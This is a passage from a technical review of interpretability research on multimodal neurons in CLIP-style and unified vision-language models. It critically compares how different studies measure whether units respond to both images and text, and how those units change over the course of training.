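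Qin and colleagues measured how much of each feature's average activation comes from images, the modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues had used on sparse autoencoders. They report its distribution only for the sparser of the two models. Most of that model's features respond to both images and text, the opposite of what Papadimitriou and colleagues found. Qin and colleagues plot the distribution but don't give the percentage of features that respond to both. They present the result as an advantage of training for sparsity over adding it afterwards.

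The results do differ, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to sparse training alone. Papadimitriou and colleagues studied other models, trained on other data, and their autoencoders learned to reconstruct embeddings (probably including the offset between images and text) rather than match image embeddings to text embeddings. The cleanest test would be to train an autoencoder on the embeddings of Qin and colleagues' own dense baseline, which their paper does not do.

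Temperature is another possible cause. CLIP normally caps its logit scale at 100, and Qin and colleagues do not give the cap for their baseline. Suppose an image's similarity to its correct caption is 0.20 higher than its similarity to the nearest wrong one. If the model then uses some of each vector's length for coordinates that only one modality uses, this margin might shrink to 0.128. At a logit scale of 100, the loss would rise by about 0.000003. At 40, it would rise by 0.0056, about two thousand times as much. A cap of 40 may discourage single-modality features whether or not the output is sparse. Training sparse models with different caps and counting the features in each would show how much of the effect comes from temperature.

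The larger linear map needed for wide outputs also adds 14 percent to the image encoder's parameters. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains in accuracy come from these extra parameters or from the sparsity.

### Do Sparse CLIP's features match in meaning?

Because the modality score ignores meaning, Qin and colleagues also found which of 98,619 English words and 80,000 randomly sampled images activated each feature most. They report that the words and images match for most features, but again give no number. One feature responds to the word "dog" and to photographs, logos and written forms of it, which meets the strict definition. Another responds to British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly city names. A third has "conjunctivitis" as its word, but some of its top images show eye makeup. The score would count all three as multimodal.

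Qin and colleagues found better evidence using a decoder-based model, which they built by attaching the sparser encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted it to name the main subject of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. In each photograph's embedding, they set to zero the features that the correct label activated most in the text encoder, and raised the top features of a randomly chosen other label. The answers moved away from the correct label and toward the new one. Because the features were chosen from words alone, this change in the answers about photographs shows that at least the strongest features mean much the same in both modalities.

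Raising many features at once, or raising them by a large amount, made the language model produce abnormally long and corrupted answers, so Qin and colleagues recommend changing only one or two features. The intervention also tests the features that a label activates most strongly, which may not be typical of all 55,296.

Clarity measures the average similarity of the images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two earlier public autoencoders and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Because Clarity uses only images, these scores suggest that the features are coherent but do not show whether they are multimodal.

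### Weights shared by images and text

A model that processes images and captions with the same weights might be expected to have more neurons that serve both. You, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Visual Representation from Modality-Shared Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, compared such a model, MS-CLIP, with a matching CLIP. They trained both from scratch on about 22 million English image-text pairs, with 12 transformer layers for each modality. They widened the text encoder from 512 to 768 dimensions to match the shape of the image encoder. Of the recipe comparisons, this one comes closest to changing a single factor.

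MS-CLIP shares the attention and MLP weights in all 12 layers but keeps the input layers, the final linear maps and the layer normalizations separate. When You and colleagues shared the normalizations too, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 33.0 to 28.4 percent, below the 31.9 percent of the unshared model of the same width.

Separate normalizations mean that the "shared" neurons are not quite the same neuron for images and text. Layer normalization standardizes a token's vector to $\hat h$, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If $g_m$ and $b_m$ are the gains and offsets for modality $m$, a neuron with input weights $w$ receives

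$$w\cdot(g_m\odot\hat h+b_m)=(w\odot g_m)\cdot\hat h+w\cdot b_m$$

so its effective weights and its threshold depend on the modality. Two modality-specific gains can make a neuron fire more readily on images than on text without any change to the weights they share. The separate final maps leave a similar freedom at the output, where each side can still scale its own coordinates.

You and colleagues did not count neurons. They measured how well the modalities separate inside the network, using a clustering score like the one that Serra and colleagues later applied to Chameleon, where 1 means complete separation. They computed it for one image and its caption at a time. The table gives the average over all layers and 50,000 pairs:

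| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Average separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders of equal width | 209 million | 31.9% | 0.278 |
| MS-CLIP | 126 million | 33.0% | 0.246 |
| MS-CLIP, first layer separate | 129 million | 35.2% | 0.235 |
| MS-CLIP, first layer separate and extra image branch | 132 million | 36.7% | 0.270 |

You et al. conclude that sharing weights between the image and text encoders fuses the modalities more, but their evidence is weak. Separate encoders have no neurons in common, yet their modality separation score is 0.278, only slightly worse than MS-CLIP's. Because the measure gives a low separation even to two separate networks, it cannot show whether a shared network has multimodal neurons.

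The table also shows that sharing more weights does not always mix the modalities more. Giving each modality its own first layer reduces both weight sharing and the separation between modalities, and the most accurate model is almost as separated as the unshared one. In MS-CLIP itself, separation falls from 0.589 in the first layer to 0.173 in the last, so separation varies much more with depth than with weight sharing.

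Even the small gain in accuracy from sharing is uncertain. When You et al. varied how many of the last layers were shared, accuracy was 30.9 percent with four shared layers, 32.9 with six and 31.3 with eleven, with no trend. The difference between MS-CLIP and its control is about the same size as these changes. You et al. also used a weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, of 0.2 on shared weights and 0.05 on the others, so regularization changed along with sharing.

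Multimodal neurons would be easy to count directly in MS-CLIP. Its MLP neurons process both image and text tokens, so the two-threshold rule that Xu and colleagues applied to LLaVA would work at every layer. MS-CLIP also processes captions without their images, so the main doubt about the LLaVA count would not apply.

LIMoE also shares one transformer between the modalities, but at some layers a router sends each token to only some of the layer's experts. Training such a model usually includes a loss that balances the load among experts, but this is not enough with two modalities. Suppose an image has 196 tokens, its caption has 16, and the layer has eight experts. An even load is about 27 tokens per expert, so the router could send all the text to one expert without upsetting the balance much.

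Mustafa and colleagues dealt with this by adding two entropy terms to the loss, calculated separately for each modality. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. One term lowers the entropy of the router's choice for each token, so that the router decides clearly. The other raises the entropy of the router's average choice over all tokens of a modality, so that the modality uses several experts. Because these terms directly influence how many experts serve each modality, the proportion of LIMoE's experts that process both images and text is partly a result of the loss, not only of sharing weights.

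Experts are also much coarser units than neurons. An expert that receives only text can't contain multimodal neurons, but one that receives both text and images may also have none, because each of its neurons may specialize in one or the other.

### Unrelated images as wrong answers

Both DeCLIP and xNCE, the modified loss of Mager and colleagues, compare images with images. DeCLIP rewards similarity between two versions of the same input, whereas xNCE rewards greater similarity between an image and its own caption than between that image and other images. The two losses should therefore affect single neurons differently.

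In the model of Yaras and colleagues, one coordinate is $\gamma$ on every image and $-\gamma$ on every caption. With $\gamma=0.6$, an image and its perfectly matching caption have a similarity of $0.64-0.36=0.28$. An unrelated caption scores $-0.36$, so the ordinary loss is close to zero. But an unrelated image has the same offset as the first image and scores $+0.36$, more than the correct caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the xNCE loss from comparing with that image alone is about 8. Without the offset, the correct caption scores 1 and the unrelated image 0, so this loss is almost zero.

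The calculation explains why xNCE closes the gap, but the effect on the share of multimodal neurons depends on which coordinates hold the offset. The Modality Dominance Score ignores signs, so the offset coordinate in this example already counts as cross-modal, and removing it would not raise the cross-modal share. If the offset instead lies in coordinates that only images or only captions use, xNCE should remove those coordinates and raise the share.

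The loss also does not penalize every kind of specialization. A coordinate that responds to background texture in photographs and never to captions raises the loss only when two unrelated images being compared share that texture. xNCE should therefore act mainly on features that nearly all images share and leave rarer visual features in place. One could test both predictions by counting neurons before and after fine-tuning, using as a control a second copy of CLIP fine-tuned for equally long on the ordinary loss.

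## How multimodal neurons change during training

Counting the neurons in a finished model doesn't show how they changed during training. One feature of Sparse CLIP, the model that Qin and colleagues trained with a wide, non-negative output, responds to the word "Messi" and to photographs of the footballer. Early in training it responded only to images, a mixed set of sports pictures. By the middle of training it had narrowed to football, and by the end it responded to Messi in both modalities. The feature became multimodal, and both its concept and the balance of its response between images and text changed. Across a whole model, the corresponding measures are the share of units that are multimodal, their activation balance and their concepts, which need not change together. The share can stay constant while many units change, if as many lose a modality as gain one.

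Few researchers have tracked multimodal neurons through training. Qin and colleagues point out that developers of open models rarely release intermediate checkpoints, so researchers who want them usually have to train a model themselves.

### Sparse CLIP from 1 to 100 percent of training

Qin and colleagues examined the sparser of their two large models at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of training. At each checkpoint they found the words and images that activated each feature most. A feature keeps the same position in the output vector across checkpoints, so they could track it without the matching that separately trained sparse autoencoders require.

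At 1 percent of training, the distribution of modality scores already looked much like the final one, with most features responding to both images and text. The main difference was that activation density, which measures how often a feature is active, weighted by how strongly, was about ten times as high as at the end. If the number of active features changed in proportion, an input that activates 260 features in the finished model would have activated about 2,600 at 1 percent. Two unrelated inputs would have shared about 120 features by chance, compared with about one at the end. The early features must have been much broader, and a broad feature can more easily respond to both modalities without representing anything specific.

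The full run made six passes over 2.2 billion pairs, or 13.2 billion pairs in total, so the first checkpoint, at one percent of training, came after about 130 million. That is more than a quarter of what the small ablation models saw in all of their training. If the large run kept their batch size of about 32,000, the model had already taken about 4,000 optimization steps. In one of the paper's captions, this checkpoint is labeled "after the first training epoch", which cannot mean a full pass over the data, because one pass out of six would be 17 percent of training. It may refer to shorter "epochs" defined in the training software. Either way, most features were already multimodal at the first checkpoint, so the checkpoints cannot show when or how they became multimodal.

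A checkpoint from before training would have helped, because even an untrained model probably has features that count as multimodal. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone. If Sparse CLIP's encoders start this way, each output coordinate is equally likely to be positive for almost all images or negative for almost all of them, and the same holds independently for captions. After the ReLU, a quarter of the features would respond to both modalities, a quarter only to images, a quarter only to text and a quarter to nothing. A third of the features that respond at all would then count as multimodal, though they would barely distinguish one input from another. The majority at 1 percent of training is larger than that, and Qin and colleagues report that the top words and images of their example features already agreed well at that point, but they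 do not say how many features show this agreement.

The concepts were far less stable than the share. A feature for the dog rose, a wild rose, first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to both the flower and the hips. Another changed from "goatee" to the actor Ryan Gosling to David Beckham. As it changed to Beckham, a different feature became the Gosling feature, so the model kept the concept in another place. The "conjunctivitis" feature began as one for eye makeup, which explains the makeup among its final images. Its text side seems to have changed more than its image side, which would make it less multimodal in the strict sense without changing its modality score.

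These are hand-picked examples, and Qin and colleagues do not report what proportion of features changed concept. They also leave open whether new knowledge or noise caused the changes. The dog rose feature's narrower concept fits the fall in density, since a feature with a narrower concept is active on fewer inputs, but narrowing does not explain the change from Gosling to Beckham.

### When CLIP learns to read

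The units that Goh and colleagues described in 2021 respond to a thing and to a picture of its written name, which requires an image encoder that can read to some degree. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, measured when ordinary CLIP models acquire this ability. They trained ViT-B/16 models on 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion image-text pairs and saved 32 evenly spaced checkpoints from each run. For the test, they used an image generator to make two pictures for each of 3,000 captions, one of the scene and one of the caption as written text. A model passes an item if the picture of the written caption is closer to that caption's text embedding than to any other.

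In all three runs, accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from the start, but reading stayed poor until about 200 million pairs and then improved abruptly. Since 200 million pairs are 78 percent of the shortest run and 16 percent of the longest, the percentage of training completed is a poor basis for comparing models. Park and colleagues also tested 114 public CLIP models and found that reading appears at around 40 percent accuracy on ImageNet, whatever the architecture.

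The ability to match an image of a written caption to an image of the scene developed even later. After more than a billion training pairs, the ViT-B/16 models did this in roughly a tenth of cases, while they matched the caption image to its text embedding in more than 70 percent. Matching the two images is closer to what the 2021 units do, because both inputs are images. If Sparse CLIP learned on the same schedule, it would have learned to read between its checkpoints at 1 percent (about 130 million pairs) and 3 percent (about 400 million). Units that link photographs to the text encoder would then have appeared before units that link photographs to written words.

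Park and colleagues did not examine neurons, however. A neuron could respond to the letters "dog" long before the model can pass their test, which requires picking out one caption among thousands. The test also scores only whether the right caption ranks first, so a steady improvement in the similarities can look like a sudden jump.

### ViT-BERT at three points in training

In a single-tower model, researchers can observe how the same neuron responds to images and to text. Li, Gong and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards a Unified Foundation Model* for ViT-BERT, a 12-block transformer that starts from the weights of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. ViT-BERT trains on unpaired images and text. It learns to classify ImageNet photographs and, separately, to restore missing words in books and Wikipedia articles and to judge whether one passage follows another. It also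 learns to imitate the predictions of a trained image model and a trained BERT. No part of the loss compares an image with a text.

Li and colleagues drew a heatmap of every block at the start of training, after 500,000 steps and after a million. Each point is a neuron. Its red value is the neuron's highest activation on 100 randomly chosen images, and its green value is its highest activation on 100 randomly chosen texts. A neuron that responds strongly to at least one image and at least one text therefore appears yellow. At the start, red and green points were scattered separately in every block. During training, the top blocks turned increasingly yellow, while red and green stayed separate in the lower blocks. This trend agrees with the count in LLaVA, where *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* places the clearest multimodal neurons in the high layers.

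The maximum is a loose criterion. A neuron that is active on a random 0.2 percent of images and 0.2 percent of texts would have about a 3 percent chance of firing on at least one of 100 images and at least one of 100 texts. If it became active on 2 percent of each, the chance would rise to 75 percent. A block could therefore turn from red and green to yellow because its neurons fire more often, even if the images and texts that activate them are unrelated. Li and colleagues suggest that a top-layer neuron might respond to both a picture of a cat and the word "cat", but they did not test this, and they give no count of yellow neurons.

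The starting weights affect the first heatmap. At step 0 the model is BERT, a language model already trained on text, and it receives image vectors it was not trained on, probably through an untrained input layer. Separate responses to images and text would be expected at this point, so they don't show that BERT lacked neurons suited to both modalities.

The training method could also have produced the difference between top and lower blocks. To keep the two tasks from interfering, Li and colleagues used a mask that assigns each weight to either the text gradient or the image gradient. All weights start assigned to text. Every 10,000 steps, the method reassigns the tenth with the smallest text gradients to images, until half of all weights have been reassigned. A larger share of weights was reassigned in the top blocks than in the lower blocks. Li and colleagues infer that the top blocks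 need fewer weights for text. But image training could also change the top blocks more as a result, which might be enough to make their neurons respond to images. Heatmaps of the version they trained without the mask would help test this explanation, but they published none.

### Correlation between matched clips and sentences

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, followed single neurons with a measure that does take matching into account. Their method passes two modalities through one shared network in turn and never tells it which image belongs to which text. To look for multimodal neurons they used Mustard, a set of 690 clips from television shows, each with the words spoken and a label for whether the speaker is being sarcastic. In their main experiments on this data set, each modality has a prediction loss of its own, and the shared network is the only connection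 between them. For neuron $j$ they computed

$$r_j=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{z^{(v)}_{ij}\}_i,\ \{z^{(t)}_{ij}\}_i\big)$$

where $z^{(v)}_{ij}$ is the neuron's activation on the visual part of clip $i$ and $z^{(t)}_{ij}$ its activation on the words of the same clip. The correlation is high if the neuron responds most to the pictures whose words also activate it most. The Modality Dominance Score has no such check.

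The correlations rose over 30 epochs of training, and several neurons ended well above the highest value that any neuron reached in an untrained copy of the network. This baseline is demanding because it accounts for the highest correlation that arose by chance among all the neurons. On clips without sarcasm, the top neurons reached correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations were lower on sarcastic clips, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between what a sarcastic speaker says and how the speaker looks. Some neurons developed strong negative correlations, meaning they were most active on the words when they were least active on the picture.

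The published curves cover only the neurons with the strongest correlations at the end of training, so they do not show what share of all neurons is multimodal. They also do not show how evenly a neuron responds to the two modalities, because a neuron ten times as active on pictures as on words can have the same correlation as one that responds equally to both. A high correlation need not come from a concept either. Longer sentences make longer clips, for instance, so a neuron that tracked length in both modalities would also have a high correlation. The correlations do rule out the explanation that undermines the ViT-BERT heatmaps, which is that neurons merely fire more often on unrelated inputs, because that would not make their responses correlated.

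### Early or gradual?

Sparse CLIP's features were mostly multimodal at the first checkpoint, whereas Li and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues describe a gradual development. The three models ran on very different clocks:

| Model | Starting weights | Loss that compares images with text | Images processed in the period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse CLIP | Random | Yes | 130 million to 13.2 billion |
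| ViT-BERT | BERT | No | 0 to 4.1 billion, with one checkpoint in between at 2 billion |
| Shared network of Gupta and colleagues | Random, on ready-made image and text features | No | 0 to about 20,000 |

The ViT-BERT figures follow from its batch size of 4,096 images. By its first checkpoint after the start, ViT-BERT had seen about 15 times as many images as Sparse CLIP had by its first, so its top blocks could have turned yellow very early without anyone noticing. Gupta and colleagues' whole experiment used fewer clips than a single batch in CLIP's training. If their model and Sparse CLIP learned at the same rate per example, which they surely do not, the change Gupta and colleagues call gradual would be over before the first Sparse CLIP checkpoint.

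The location of the units also matters. CLIP's loss acts directly on its output coordinates, so one would expect them to become multimodal quickly. In ViT-BERT, nothing rewards a middle-layer neuron for responding to both modalities, so any overlap has to be a side effect of shared weights. "Early" and "gradual" are therefore compatible, because they describe different units under different training pressures. Only the Sparse CLIP description refers to the share of units that are multimodal.

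### More multimodal neurons without any change in the neurons

A neuron can become multimodal even if its weights never change. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* showed this for GPT-J at the end of training. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026) later followed a similar system through its checkpoints. The researchers joined a frozen CLIP image encoder to a frozen Gemma language model and trained only the connector between them, on captions. At each checkpoint, they compared Gemma's internal states for pictures of 32 kinds of object with its states for texts naming those objects. Their score is the probability that a picture of the right object ranks above a picture of another object, so 0.5 is chance.

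The score started near chance and rose during training when the researchers compared the states only along directions tied to the concept's vocabulary. It stayed near chance throughout when they used cosine similarity between whole states. They fitted the mapping from states to vocabulary at the final checkpoint and used it for all the earlier ones, so the early checkpoints may look less aligned than they were.

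They did not count neurons, but a count of Gemma's MLP neurons at each checkpoint would probably show a growing multimodal share, as the connector learned to make images activate neurons that already responded to words. Such an increase would come from changes in the connector, not in the neurons. The growth of yellow in ViT-BERT could partly come from changes in its image input layer, which was learning at the same time as its blocks.

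### Joint pretraining and separate MLPs

The largest recent study of how images and text interact during training is *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford. They trained language models from scratch to predict text, caption images and generate images, without a contrastive loss. They did not count neurons, but one of their experiments is relevant to how useful such counts are. They took a transformer that uses the same weights for both modalities and gave each modality its own copy of certain parts. The table compares the results with those of models trained on one modality alone. Lower is better in both columns.

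| Parts with a copy for each modality | Change in text perplexity | Change in image-generation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| MLPs | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| MLPs and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| MLPs, attention and final normalization | about 0 | about 0 |

With separate MLPs, no MLP neuron receives both image and text tokens, so the multimodal share, by the definition used for LLaVA, is zero throughout training. Yet each modality helped the other most in this design, and that help must have passed through the shared attention and normalization. A model can therefore transfer what it learns between modalities without multimodal MLP neurons, and a rising share is not a reliable sign of such transfer.

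The researchers used artificially simple data for this comparison, strings of repeated letters and plain backgrounds, to make the differences large. On realistic data the advantage was small. A mixture-of-experts model with 13.5 billion parameters scored 52.9 percent on language tests and 41.4 percent on questions about images, while a fully shared model with 3.5 billion parameters scored 52.0 and 40.5 percent. In the mixture-of-experts model, only two of the 16 experts active on each token are reserved for one modality, and the other 14 may serve both.

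In another experiment, the researchers trained models on up to 800 billion tokens of pure text, then continued each for 200 billion tokens of mixed data. The MLPs for images started from random weights in every run. The longer the text phase had lasted, the weaker the activations of these MLPs were and the less attention the model paid to image tokens, an effect the paper calls "vision laziness". Weak activations do not prove that a model makes little use of an MLP. Still, different starting points could distort comparisons of activation balance across models, since ViT-BERT begins as a finished language model and Sparse CLIP learns both modalities from scratch. When the researchers kept the total amount of image data equal, introducing images only after 60 percent of training lowered the score on visual questions modestly, from 41.4 to 40.7.

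### The missing census

No published study seems to have counted multimodal neurons at successive checkpoints under several contrastive training recipes. We therefore don't know whether DeCLIP, for instance, has fewer cross-modal coordinates than CLIP from the beginning or loses them later. We also don't know whether a low temperature creates single-modality units or only preserves those present at random initialization.

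A study of images alone comes closest to the design such a census would need. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for every combination of layer and checkpoint in a vision transformer. To decide whether a feature from one combination exists in another, they correlated its activations on a set of images with both the original autoencoder's output for that feature on the new activations and the best-matching feature of the new autoencoder. They kept the higher correlation. Features moved between layers mainly early in training, more often toward earlier layers than deeper ones, and the deeper layers settled first. The method probably overstates how long features persist, because the best of many candidates will correlate to some extent by chance.

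In CLIP, too, the depth of a class of neurons can shift. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports that the neurons that memorize most are in the lower layers early in training and in the later layers afterwards. Memorization is a different property from multimodality, but this result is a reason not to assume that multimodal neurons peak in the later layers throughout training just because they do in the finished model.

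Checkpoint timing would matter as much as the method. Yaras and colleagues saw the modality gap widen within the first ten steps of training, but Sparse CLIP's first checkpoint came thousands of steps later. Park and colleagues' shortest run has a checkpoint every 8 million pairs, or about every 490 steps, so even counting neurons at those checkpoints would miss the first steps. To cover them, someone would have to repeat the start of the run and save the model every few steps.
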